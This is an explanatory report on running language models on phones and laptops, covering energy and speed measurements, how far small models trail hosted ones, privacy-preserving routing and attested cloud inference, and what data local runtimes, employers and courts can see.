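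The model still needs enough memory for all its experts, because the router may pick any of them for the next token. In Q4_K_M, OLMoE takes up about 4 gigabytes. If a phone runs short of memory and moves unused experts to storage, generation pauses whenever the router picks one of them. The design suits devices with plenty of memory and modest bandwidth, so it fits expensive phones and many laptops better than cheap phones.

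### Eight models on one phone

The most thorough energy measurements on a single phone come from a March 2026 study by Ehsani and colleagues. They used llama.cpp on the Galaxy S25 Ultra to run eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion weights, each in two quantisation formats, Q4_K_M and IQ4_XS. Each model summarised the same short text 30 times in each format.

Measuring energy on an unmodified phone takes some care. A USB cable would have charged the battery, so they controlled the phone wirelessly. An app recorded the battery's voltage and current every tenth of a second, which gives the power. They also left the phone idle for two hours with the screen on, and subtracted the average idle power:

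energy = sum of (measured power − idle power) × time interval

Each summary took about 50 joules with Qwen2-0.5B and more than 300 with Gemma-2-9B. Averaged over 100 tokens, that is about 0.5 to more than 3 joules per token, including the energy used to read the prompt. *Pushing Large Language Models to the 6G Edge* (2023) puts a full iPhone battery at about 50,000 joules. One summary would use 0.1 per cent of that charge with the smallest model and 0.6 per cent with the largest.

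Ehsani and colleagues ranked the models on each measure, with 1 as the best. The table gives the average ranks and the approximate size of the weights at 4.9 bits each.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Size at 4.9 bits | Speed rank | Energy rank | Peak memory rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.5 | 0.3 GB | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 0.9 GB | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 | 1.7 GB | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3 |
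| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1 | 1.9 GB | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 | 4.2 GB | 2.1 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 4.7 GB | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 4.9 GB | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.0 | 5.5 GB | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8 |

For dense models, size largely determines both speed and energy use. OLMoE, which is not dense, is an exception, as the formulas predict. It needed more memory than the 3-billion-weight models but was faster and used less energy than Qwen2.5-1.5B.

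Quality was harder to measure. Ehsani and colleagues first used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a summary with one a person wrote. Small models often scored higher than large ones because they copied long passages from the source, while the large models rephrased it. So the researchers had another language model judge the summaries for coherence and faithfulness. On this measure Gemma-2-9B came first and Qwen2-0.5B did much worse. Qwen2.5-7B beat the larger Llama-3.1-8B and used less energy. For everyday use, the researchers recommend models of around 3 billion weights, such as Qwen2.5-3B.

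These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones of the same size generally write better. *AgentStop* (2026), a study of saving energy by stopping unpromising agent tasks early, cites a two- to threefold yearly improvement in what local models achieve per watt on simpler tasks. The quality ranking is therefore out of date, but the energy figures should hold up better because a new dense model with 8 billion weights still has to move all of them.

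### Fewer bits do not always save energy

In the phone tests, IQ4_XS reliably needed less memory than Q4_K_M, but Q4_K_M was slightly better on energy, speed and delay. These differences were statistically clear but small compared with those between models. Ehsani and colleagues think the processor uses as much energy looking up values in the codebook as the smaller file saves. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the totals and did not measure the lookups separately. IQ4_XS is useful when a model would otherwise not quite fit in memory.

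They go too far, though, in concluding that a model's architecture decides battery life and its quantization does not, because the two formats they tested differ by only a fraction of a bit per weight. Taherin and colleagues compared a wider range on the Jetson Orin, where quantizing Qwen2.5-1.5B from 16 bits to Q4_K_M cut its energy use by more than half, from 1.14 to 0.51 joules per token.

The steps in between were less regular. The 6-bit format Q6_K used about as much energy per token as the 8-bit Q8_0, but it drew 43 watts compared with 35 for Q8_0, and the graphics processor ran 5 degrees hotter. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (2026) tested 18 models on two phones and a server, and also found that energy per token did not fall steadily as the number of bits decreased. The most efficient settings differed between the two phones. Going from 16 bits to about 4 thus reliably saves energy,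 but the best choice among formats of similar size depends on the chip and the runtime.

The runtime can also save energy without changing the model. Phone processors combine fast cores with slower ones that use less power. A fast core gains little during decoding if it spends much of its time waiting for memory. *MNN-AECS* (2025) describes a version of the MNN runtime that picks low-power cores for decoding. This version cut energy use by an average of 23 per cent across seven phones and tablets without slowing the models down, and used 39 to 78 per cent less energy than llama.cpp, ExecuTorch and other runtimes. *EnerInfer* (2026) reports that adjusting the clock speeds of a phone's NPU and memory produced 38 per cent more tokens per joule from those two parts. Ehsani and colleagues ran llama.cpp on eight processor threads throughout, so the same phone could probably use much less energy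 than they measured.

### Long prompts and heat

Decoding took most of the time in the Galaxy S25 Ultra tests, but Wang and colleagues found that prefill took most of it on the Pixel 8 Pro. With a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-2B, prefill took an average of 9.3 seconds, while each decoding step took about 55 milliseconds. They also compared 16-bit Pythia models with 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. Decoding took 10 times as long on the larger model, rising from 0.015 to 0.15 seconds per token, while prefill took 158 times as long, rising from 0.012 to 1.9 seconds per token.

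At 1.9 seconds per token, the phone would take more than half an hour to process the hospital letter before producing the first word of the summary. This delay seems to reflect a weakness in the software more than a fundamental limit of phones. Prefill should be the more efficient phase, because the processor can fetch a weight once and use it for many tokens of the prompt. Wang and colleagues, who ran the models with MLC LLM on the phone's graphics processor, attribute the delay to the lack of support for parallel prefill, along with limited computing power and bandwidth. On the newer Samsung phone, llama.cpp ran models up to six times as large without prefill becoming the main delay, though with a prompt of only about 100 tokens.

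A long prompt, such as one containing a long document, delays the start of the reply on any hardware. When Taherin and colleagues increased the prompt from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the wait for the first token grew by a factor of 5.0 to 5.7. Devices generated 5,000-token replies at almost the same speed per token as 1,000-token replies.

Laptop measurements by Hariharan and colleagues give a better idea of how long the letter would take. On an ordinary processor, Gemma 1B read news articles at 58 tokens a second and wrote summaries at 21. At those rates, it would take 17 seconds to read a thousand-token letter and 7 seconds to write a 150-token summary. On the RTX 3060, it read at 3,100 tokens a second and wrote at 161, so both steps together would take just over a second. The graphics processor sped up reading far more than writing, as expected if arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits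 decoding.

Heat adds to these delays when the device works for longer. A phone has no fan and loses heat only through its case. If the chip gets too hot, the phone lowers its clock speed, which is called throttling. Ehsani and colleagues point out that throttling can also raise total energy use, because the phone draws power for longer. They avoided it by letting the phone rest for 200 seconds after each summary, so their results describe a cool phone doing one short job. Someone who summarises a stack of letters without a break, or does it in the sun while the phone is charging, should expect slower replies.

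The Jetson boards never got hot enough to throttle while handling one request at a time. But they have power budgets of 30 to 130 watts, and the Orin drew about 40 watts to run a 1.5-billion-parameter model. No phone could get rid of that much heat for long, so the boards' steady speeds are a poor guide to a phone's performance.

### When a server costs the phone less energy

A phone uses more energy to generate a longer answer. *Keyword Matters* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects smartphone energy use, describes the relationship as almost linear. Asking for a shorter summary is therefore one of the simplest ways to save battery.

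Fetching the answer from a server usually saves the device more energy. S2 Group's *Awesome and Dark Tactics* (2025), a catalogue of software design choices and their energy use, summarises an experiment by Vincenzo Stoico and Ivano Malavolta. For texts of 100, 500 and 1,000 words, the user's device used 3.5 to 8.9 times as much energy to generate the text as to fetch it from a server. S2 Group also reports that generating 1,000 words on the device took about nine times as much energy as generating 100.

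Using the server drained less battery at every length in that comparison. A local model might use less for a reply of a few words, or where a weak signal makes the phone's radio use more power, but such cases must be fairly limited. The difference hardly matters for a single summary, since even Gemma-2-9B used well under 1 per cent of a battery.

Battery use matters much more for agents. According to *AgentStop*, Gemma 2B uses about 0.1 per cent of an iPhone 14 Pro's battery for every 100 tokens it writes. A coding agent may need to write tens of thousands of tokens, and at that rate 20,000 would use a fifth of the battery. The model also uses power to read its input, which is often ten times as long as the output when the task involves searching for information. An owner who wants to keep such work private may need to run the agent on a plugged-in laptop.

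These comparisons count only the energy the user's device consumes. A server also uses electricity, but it can be more efficient by batching, or processing many people's requests at once. The server reads each weight from memory once and applies it to the next token of every reply in the batch, whereas a phone with one user has to read all the weights to produce a single token. In *The Battery Price of edge AI*, local inference was on average three times less energy-efficient than batched inference on the server.

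Those researchers also estimated the total environmental impact per token and found no realistic assumptions under which the phone did better. Manufacturing the device accounted for 88 to 90 per cent of the impact, and electricity for the rest. That share depends on how much of the phone's manufacture one attributes to the model. Running a model adds little impact if the owner would have bought the same phone anyway and replaces it no sooner. It adds more if heavy use wears out the battery early, or if people buy more powerful phones to run larger models.

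## What smaller models can do, and when work goes to a server

A model small enough to run on a phone or laptop is less capable than the best hosted models. Researchers often measure the gap as the number of months since the best hosted model had the same score. This lag depends heavily on which open-weight models they count, because the best open-weight models also need a data centre.

### How far behind local models are

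In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for some skills, including 6 to 7 months for hacking.

These estimates put no limit on the size of the model. The open-weight model Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion weights. In a typical 4-bit format, they take up about 127 gigabytes, roughly four times the memory of a top gaming graphics card.

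Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer hardware, from August 2025, covers models that fit on one NVIDIA RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory that cost under $2,500. After allowing for the memory used by the KV cache and the runtime, Epoch put the limit at about 40 billion weights in 4-bit form. It then drew one trend line through the best scores of models that fit and another through the best scores of all models, and measured the average distance between the lines.

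| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two replies people prefer | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, close to the 75 per cent that OpenAI's hosted model o1 had scored seven months earlier.

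Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The LM Arena result fits this warning, since people there judge replies to their own questions. Epoch also assumed a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, but models that reason at length before answering can write 20,000. The larger cache would cut the limit from 40 billion weights to about 25 billion, unless the developer used a method that shrinks the cache.

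The evidence on phones is more limited. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that 23 months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, it was matched by Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model that runs on a phone. But this comparison rests on HumanEval, a single test of short programming problems.

In Epoch's data, how far a model of this size lags behind hosted models depends heavily on the test. Hunyuan-4B, a Tencent model with about 4 billion weights, came out in August 2025. It scored 61 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, about level with the best hosted models of autumn 2024. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52 per cent, only slightly above Anthropic's Claude 2.1 from November 2023. It was therefore less than a year behind on the first test and nearly two years behind on the second. Perhaps it had too few weights to store as many facts as larger models, or Tencent had trained it with tests like GPQA-Diamond in mind.

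Even an accurate lag needs some care, because the same number of months means a bigger difference when hosted models are improving quickly.

### What small models do well and badly

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of local and hosted models. They tested more than 20 local models on about a million questions. Half came from real ChatGPT conversations, and most of the rest were reasoning questions, largely in science and mathematics.

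The headline result is that local models can answer 88.7 per cent of these questions, but a question counted as answered if any one of the models got it right. A user does not know in advance which model that will be. Luck also helps with so many models. If 20 models guessed independently on a multiple-choice question with ten options, at least one would be right 88 per cent of the time.

Single-model scores are a better guide. On average, Qwen3-4B answered 49.6 per cent of the questions correctly, Qwen3-14B 60.0 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 71.4 per cent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call GPT-OSS-120B local because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses fewer than 20 billion weights per token. The computer still has to store about 120 billion weights, so the model fits on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory but not on an ordinary laptop.

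The table below gives their scores as percentages, with the approximate size of each model's weights in a 4-bit format.

| Model | Size at 4 bits | Chat | Reasoning | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Hosted only | 81.9 | 82.9 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 127 GB | Used for comparison | 70.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65 GB | 89.2 | 65.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18 GB | 76.1 | 69.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12 GB | 77.3 | 67.3 | 73.4 |
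| Qwen3-14B | 8 GB | 48.9 | 60.0 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 50.2 | 57.9 | 73.3 |

The chat column shows how often a language model acting as judge rated a model's reply at least as good as Qwen3-235B's. GPT-OSS-120B beat GPT-5 on this measure, which suggests that everyday questions are too easy, or the judge too crude, to separate strong models. The gap is clearer in the reasoning column, where GPT-5 was 13 points ahead of the best open-weight model and 25 points ahead of Qwen3-8B, the only model in the table that might fit on a good phone.

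Local models therefore do best at ordinary writing, advice and general information, and worst at specialised technical questions. In healthcare, GPT-OSS-120B scored 89 per cent on chat questions, 79 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 48 per cent on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions. Asking whether two drugs are safe together is closer to the exam questions than to the chat questions, so a small model is much less trustworthy there than when summarising a hospital letter.

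Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that local models still fail 95 per cent of the hardest reasoning problems. This is largely true by definition, since they chose those problems because current local models could not solve them. A more informative figure is the share of such problems among the reasoning problems they sorted by difficulty, which was 16.5 per cent.

Small models struggle most as agents, which have to get many steps right in a row. On GAIA, a test of research tasks that require tools, Qwen3-30B completed 6.4 per cent of tasks on an Apple M4 Max computer. MiniMax-M2.5, a much larger model compressed to fit the same machine, completed 14.2 per cent. Both scored about 2 percentage points higher on a server and ran about 11 times as fast. The local hardware thus mostly reduced speed, and the low scores came mainly from the models.

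Hardware and compression may reduce performance more on phones. A 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B scored 44.5 per cent on the M4 Max but 38.0 per cent on an iPhone 16 Pro, where it took 37 seconds per question instead of 3.5. The researchers attribute this to the phone's compression method and limited memory. The phone results deserve some caution because the researchers also report a 16-bit run whose weights alone would have filled the phone's 8 gigabytes of memory.

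### Sending the hard questions to a server

A hybrid system uses a program called a router to send each request to either a local model or a hosted one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million requests, shared between four small models on M4 Max computers and Qwen3-235B on a server. A perfect router would have kept about 81 per cent of requests local and used 80 per cent less energy than sending every request to the server. A router that chose correctly 80 per cent of the time would have saved 64 per cent. Servers run the same model more efficiently than local devices do, so these savings came from using smaller models.

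The simulation assumed that any request the router got wrong would go to the large model. In practice, a router may send a hard question to the small model, and the user may never find out that the answer is wrong.

This kind of router also doesn't protect privacy. It sends a question about a rare disease to the server because the question is hard, even if it is very personal. A router meant to protect the user has to check requests for personal information.

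### How PRISM divides a request

Zhan, Shen and colleagues, in *PRISM*, describe a router that does this. It runs on the user's device and works in four stages.

The first stage rates how sensitive the request is. Software searches the text for names, places, dates, diagnoses and similar details, and gives each type a weight between 0 and 1. A person's name has a higher weight than a nationality. The software adds the weights to get a risk score. If the text contains a word such as "I" or names a person, the software marks every detail it found as needing protection. It would protect "Tokyo" in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo" but not in a question about which country Tokyo is in.

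In the second stage, a small classifier uses the score and the marked details to choose a route. Low-risk requests, such as a mathematics problem, go to the cloud unchanged. High-risk ones, such as a question about the user's own bipolar disorder, stay on the device. Requests in between use both the cloud and the device.

The third stage applies only to these in-between requests. The device replaces the marked details at random before it sends the text, using a method that satisfies local differential privacy. A random procedure *M* meets this standard if, for any two possible true values *x* and *x′* and any output *y*:

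Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) = *y*]

Whatever the provider receives must have been nearly as likely if the true detail had been different. The number ε limits how much the likelihood can differ. At ε = 0.1, one true value can make an output at most 1.11 times as likely as another value would. At ε = 5, the limit is 148 times, which is little protection.

PRISM meets the standard with a technique called randomised response. If a detail has *K* possible values, the device sends the true one with probability

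*p* = e^ε / (e^ε + *K* − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Suppose a letter mentions Leeds, and the list of possible cities is Leeds, York and Hull. With ε = 1, the device sends Leeds 58 per cent of the time and each of the other cities 21 per cent. The ratio between 58 and 21 is about 2.7, or e¹, exactly the limit.

The device does this twice for each detail. It first randomises the category, so that a place might become a date, and then picks a value from the resulting category. The total ε is the sum of ε₁ for the category and ε₂ for the value. The sensitivity weight *w* determines the split:

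ε₁ = ε × *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*) × α)

α is a setting between 0 and 1. With a total ε of 1, a weight of 0.8 and an α of 0.5, the category gets 0.89 of the ε and the value gets 0.11. With three categories of three values each, the true detail stays unchanged about one time in five.

Zhan and colleagues describe a larger ε₁ as stronger protection for the category, but a larger ε means less noise. For a highly sensitive detail such as a name, PRISM is therefore more likely to keep the category and scramble the name. That may well be better, since the name is what identifies the patient.

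The altered text can be very strange. In one example, a user wants to visit New York in August with a friend called Alice, but the cloud model receives a request about going to Bibury in 2006 with "my friend Monday".

The fourth stage repairs the result. The cloud model writes only a sketch, a short outline of an answer that leaves out the altered details. A small model on the device then writes the final reply from the sketch and the original request, which never left the device.

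Zhan and colleagues tested PRISM on 160 requests about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge. The device was a laptop with an RTX 3070 graphics processor, and GPT-4o scored the replies out of 10. Two methods in the table add noise to every request, one to all the words and the other only to names and details. The energy figures cover the laptop but not the server.

| Method | Time | Laptop energy | Quality |
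|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 5.1 s | 296 J | 8.14 |
| PRISM | 7.9 s | 687 J | 6.88 |
| Noise in names and details | 21.2 s | 1,771 J | 5.94 |
| Noise in all words | 20.6 s | 1,708 J | 5.72 |
| Device only | 17.8 s | 1,574 J | 5.09 |

PRISM was faster than running everything on the laptop and gave better answers, though it did not match the cloud. Much of the gain probably came from sending harmless requests straight to the server. A quarter of the test requests were general-knowledge questions with nothing private in them. These averages do not show how PRISM did on the medical requests. The choice of small model can also matter. With GPT-4o in the cloud, the quality score was about 7 for three of the four small models but only 5.28 for TinyLlama, the smallest.

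### What a routed request still reveals

Zhan and colleagues measured quality, time and energy, but did not test whether anyone could work out the hidden details. There are several reasons to think a provider often could.

PRISM changes only the details it recognises, and everything else goes to the provider as ordinary text. Even with a false name and date, a letter about an unusual operation followed by months of physiotherapy could identify the patient to somebody who knew about the case. Zhan and colleagues make the same point about simpler methods that mask names. If one text says that someone walks a black dog after dinner, and another mentions the owner of the black dog, a reader can link the two.

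The mathematical guarantee is also limited because it covers each marked detail separately. For a letter with ten such details, each with an ε of 1, the limit for the whole letter is an ε of 10. Repetition weakens the guarantee in the same way. If the user asks five questions about the letter and the device draws new random replacements each time, "Leeds" will probably turn up more often than "York" or "Hull".

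Mistakes by the router are worse, because a request it wrongly rates as harmless goes to the provider without added noise. The provider can also see when the request arrived and which internet address it came from. A hybrid system therefore reduces what the provider learns, but it is less private than a model that runs entirely on the device.

### Attested cloud inference

Apple and Google have instead tried sending the whole request, unaltered, to a server built to stop the company's own staff from reading it. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 and, according to TechInformed, first used it for suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries in its Recorder app.

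Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a design in which the phone, before sending a request, proves to a separate server that it is a genuine device and receives an anonymous token. The token lets it use the service without revealing who the user is. The request then passes through a relay run by another company, so Google's servers don't see the phone's internet address.

The server that receives the request runs inside an enclave, a part of the machine that the processor isolates from the rest. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's administrator can't read it. In a step called attestation, the processor also signs a statement of which software is running in the enclave. Google's systems compare this statement with a list of approved software, and the server can use the secret key that decrypts requests only if the statement matches. The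 phone encrypts the letter with the corresponding public key, so a server that fails the check can't read it.

The enclave sends the letter over encrypted connections to other servers that have passed similar checks. Google's own chips run the model, and another server checks the reply against Google's content rules before it goes back to the phone. Google says the system discards the user's data when the session ends.

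A provider can thus keep some control over its model without letting its staff read the conversations, because a filter inside the sealed system can block harmful replies. But without names or lasting records, Google would find it much harder to ban a user or investigate a series of attacks.

Google also publishes a digest of each program before the program handles users' data. A digest is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Anyone with a copy of the program can use the digest to check that it is the one Google listed, but not to learn what the program does. At launch, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence themselves, although Google planned to let them.

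Apple's system has similar aims. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) lists five requirements for the system. The server must keep nothing after the reply, and technical barriers must enforce the privacy rules. Staff must have no special access while the system is running, attackers must not be able to single out one user, and outsiders must be able to verify Apple's claims.

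Until 2026 Apple ran this system only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June it announced that it would also use Google Cloud, for work such as complex reasoning and tasks that use tools. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of protection there: NVIDIA's for the graphics processors, Intel's for the ordinary processors, and a Google security chip called Titan that the checks rely on. According to Fierce Network's *Apple tries to prove trust is portable with Google Cloud private AI*, Apple retains "complete control" over the software.

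### What the user still has to trust

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) is a review of Google's system that the security firm NCC Group carried out at Google's request. The reviewers found that the system protects users well against a dishonest employee, but that Google could still expose their data if it decided to "as a whole organization". For example, it could approve an altered server that secretly sent out a copy of each request.

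Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, or split a calculation so that no single company sees the input, but both methods are far too slow for a language model. A chip therefore has to process the readable text, and its maker could have built in a way to copy it.

With Apple's system on Google Cloud, the user relies on Apple for the software, on Intel, NVIDIA and Google for the hardware protections, and on Google to guard the building. This makes it harder for any one company to read the user's text on purpose, but a flaw in any one company's part may weaken the whole system.

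NCC Group spent 100 working days on the review. It found that someone who could compare the timing of messages through the relay might sometimes identify a user, though it thought this would be difficult. Google replied that the large number of users makes such matching hard. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD processors that provide the enclaves.

That gap matters because enclaves have known weaknesses. Since 2025, academic researchers have attacked Intel and AMD processors by placing inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory, and in some cases have obtained the secret keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. These attacks require physical access to the server, so they are of little use to a remote hacker. But the company that owns the data centre has that access, and attestation is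 supposed to protect the user from that company too.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can also defeat the protection. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a security firm's review of a similar system for WhatsApp, identified 28 issues and rated 8 as high severity. One was that the attestation did not prove it was recent, so an attacker could reuse an old one from a server that had since changed.

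Attested inference protects the hospital letter well against a curious employee or someone who later steals the provider's stored data. If the system works as described, it also deletes old conversations, so the provider has none to hand over to a court. The letter is much less protected against the provider itself, or against a government that could force the provider to change the system. Someone worried about either would do better to accept a weaker model and keep the letter on the laptop.

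## Which data stays on the device and which leaves it

A runtime that keeps the consultant's letter on the laptop may still use the internet to download the model or check for updates, and the program around it may send out a web search. The table below shows who can see which data when someone runs a downloaded model in llama.cpp, Ollama or LM Studio on an employer-managed laptop.

The model provider here is whoever supplies the model file, and the network observer is whoever runs the Wi-Fi or internet connection. The last column lists what a court could obtain by ordering the laptop's owner or a company to hand over records.

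| Data | Model provider | Software maker | Network observer | Employer | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Full text, if it monitors the laptop | Any copy saved on the laptop |
| Reply | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Full text, if it monitors the laptop | Any copy saved on the laptop |
| Retrieved documents | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, if they are already on the laptop | Any file on the laptop | The files and any stored extracts |
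| Model downloads | Which file, and the internet address | Ollama: which model. LM Studio: search terms. llama.cpp: nothing | Which site, and roughly how much data | Which site, and the file | Download records, and the file |
| Update checks | Nothing | Ollama: internet address. LM Studio: also app version and operating system. llama.cpp: depends on how the user installed it | Which site, and when | Which site, and when | The maker's records, if it kept any |
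| Usage reports | Nothing | Ollama: possibly app version and number of requests. Others: nothing | Which site, and when | Which site, and when | The maker's records, if it kept any |
| Tool calls and web searches | Nothing, unless it runs the tool | The query, if it runs the search | Which site, and when | Full text, if it monitors the laptop | Records of whoever ran the tool |

The top three rows are the main reason to use a local model. They also cover documents that the user adds to a chat. According to LM Studio's *Offline Operation*, the program processes these documents on the laptop without needing a connection. The employer and the court can see more than the others because they can access the laptop itself. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) recovered complete conversations from LM Studio's files on the device.

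Some independent evidence supports these rows. Ganglani (2026), in *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, recorded the network traffic of a computer running Ollama and reports that no conversation text went to a cloud provider. Brethof AI's *Ollama CLI review* found that Ollama still answered with the network off, which confirms that inference needs no remote server but doesn't show what the program sends once it reconnects. Both tests covered only Ollama, so users of LM Studio's closed-source app have to trust the company or record the traffic themselves.

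### What the software makers receive

LM Studio checks for updates whenever someone opens it on macOS or Windows. Each check sends the company the app version, the operating system and the computer's IP address (LM Studio, 2026). The company promises that it collects no telemetry, but it also uses these checks to learn what hardware and software its users have, which is one of the purposes of telemetry. The checks don't include any content from chats.

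When a user searches for a model in LM Studio, the app also sends the search terms to the company, which describes them as anonymised, and contacts Hugging Face to fetch details of the models. Most searches reveal little, but someone looking for a model trained on psychiatric notes may reveal more than they intended.

Ollama downloads its own updates automatically on macOS and Windows, while Linux users update it by running the installation script again. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (March 2026) reserves the right to collect the app version, the number of requests, the IP address, an approximate location and details of model downloads. It excludes the text of prompts and replies. It does not specify whether the number of requests includes those to local models. If the count includes them, Ollama could tell how heavily someone uses a local model, but not what for.

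llama.cpp's developers promise no telemetry, but the site that supplies the program, usually a package manager or GitHub, can record the download, as Hugging Face can for the weights.

If the user runs a model through a separate chat program, the company behind that program may also receive data. Raycast, a launcher for Mac users, can send prompts to Ollama on the same machine. Raycast promises in *Local Models* that prompts, attachments and replies stay between the two programs, unless the chat uses tools that run on Raycast's servers, such as image generation. The chat history also goes to those servers if the user has switched on Cloud Sync.

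Ganglani warns that some programs of this kind send details that identify the machine and resend the whole conversation after an error. The resending is less of a concern when the program is talking to a local server, because the repeated text goes to the same laptop.

### Cloud models behind a local address

Ollama's cloud service is harder to notice than an update check. Programs send their requests to Ollama at port 11434 on the laptop, and Ollama forwards a request to its own servers if it names a cloud model. datawookie's *Ollama Cloud* (2026) uses `gpt-oss:120b-cloud` as an example. The request needs no password or key because the copy of Ollama on the laptop is already signed in to the user's account. A local address in a program's settings therefore doesn't guarantee that the text stays on the laptop.

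Ollama's cloud features are on by default. Brethof AI confirmed this for version 0.40.8 in October 2026, and Ollama's *Cloud* still describes turning them off as optional. The newest version listed in Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) is 0.40.17-rc3, a test release from 20 November. The default setting only makes the features available. A prompt leaves the laptop if the user has signed in to an Ollama account and a person or program then selects a cloud model or runs a web search. Brethof AI reports that the cloud features otherwise fetch only lists of models, but Ollama's FAQ does not confirm this.

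Users can avoid running a cloud model by accident if they turn off Ollama's cloud features. According to Ollama's *FAQ*, they do this by setting `disable_ollama_cloud` to true in a settings file, or by setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1`, and then restarting the program. The log then shows "Ollama cloud disabled: true". Any attempt to run a cloud model will then fail, according to the notes to the code change, Ollama's *add ability to disable cloud*. For medical letters, this is a much better safeguard than remembering which model names end in "cloud", though it does not stop updates or model downloads.

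Ollama promises not to store or log the content of prompts and replies sent through its cloud service, and never to train models on them. But its privacy policy lists "model inference providers" among the outside companies that help run the service, so a prompt may pass through a company the user has never heard of.

LM Studio also has cloud models and web search, but customers must buy them and then choose to use them. The company promises that neither it nor its suppliers keep requests after answering them. LM Studio's default is safer for careless users because they can't send data to a cloud model without first buying access.

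### What the network and the employer can tell

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how someone who watches encrypted traffic to a hosted model can infer sensitive details of a conversation from the size, number and timing of the data packets. Local network administrators, internet companies and governments that monitor undersea cables could all do this. A local model exchanges nothing with a server while it writes, so there is no traffic pattern to analyse.

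Network records can still show that somebody has installed such a program. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address, usually through a server that the employer runs or can monitor. Splunk's *Local LLM Framework DNS Query*, a detection rule for company security teams, searches these lookups for names connected with Hugging Face, LM Studio and similar services. This catches downloads and update checks, but it would miss an employee who brought the model in on a USB stick and stayed offline.

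Looking at the laptop works better. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an open-source Windows program that looks for AI software employees have installed without approval. It checks running programs, their open connections and leftover folders, but does not read any content. In all five test runs, it found a simulated local model server from the port the server was using. On one of the researchers' own computers, it also found a folder that remained after Ollama was uninstalled.

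These were small tests on a single workstation, with 12 artificial agents, and the program missed an agent that ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. Even so, they show that an employee should not count on hiding a local model from an employer who manages the machine. To find out what the employee typed, the employer needs more intrusive software, such as a screen or keystroke recorder, which many employers have.

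### What a provider keeps and a court can demand

Local processing removes the provider's copy of the conversation. How much that is worth depends on how long the provider would have kept it.

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider deletes each prompt and reply as soon as it has answered, but these agreements have exceptions. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to Anthropic's models, tells its customers that Anthropic deletes their text unless the law requires Anthropic to keep it or Anthropic needs it to deal with malicious use. *AI Privacy*, from the code editor maker Zed, makes an exception for models whose provider insists on keeping data for safety reasons.

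Those exceptions have grown as models have become more capable. Since June 2026, businesses that use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 have had to let Anthropic keep their conversations for 30 days. This serves the company's interest in catching misuse but conflicts with customers' interest in having no record kept. Anthropic later announced a softer rule, under which customers with zero-retention agreements would store the data themselves or with an approved cloud company.

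A court can also override a promise to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers worried that OpenAI was deleting evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their work. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removes a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but the order required it to keep deleted chats from its free, Plus, Pro and Team users, along with the text of many business customers who used its API. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI did not store their text.

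OpenAI objected that the order to preserve chats broke its commitments to hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June 2025. The duty to preserve new chats ended in late September, after the two sides reached an agreement, but the publishers could still seek the logs OpenAI had already set aside.

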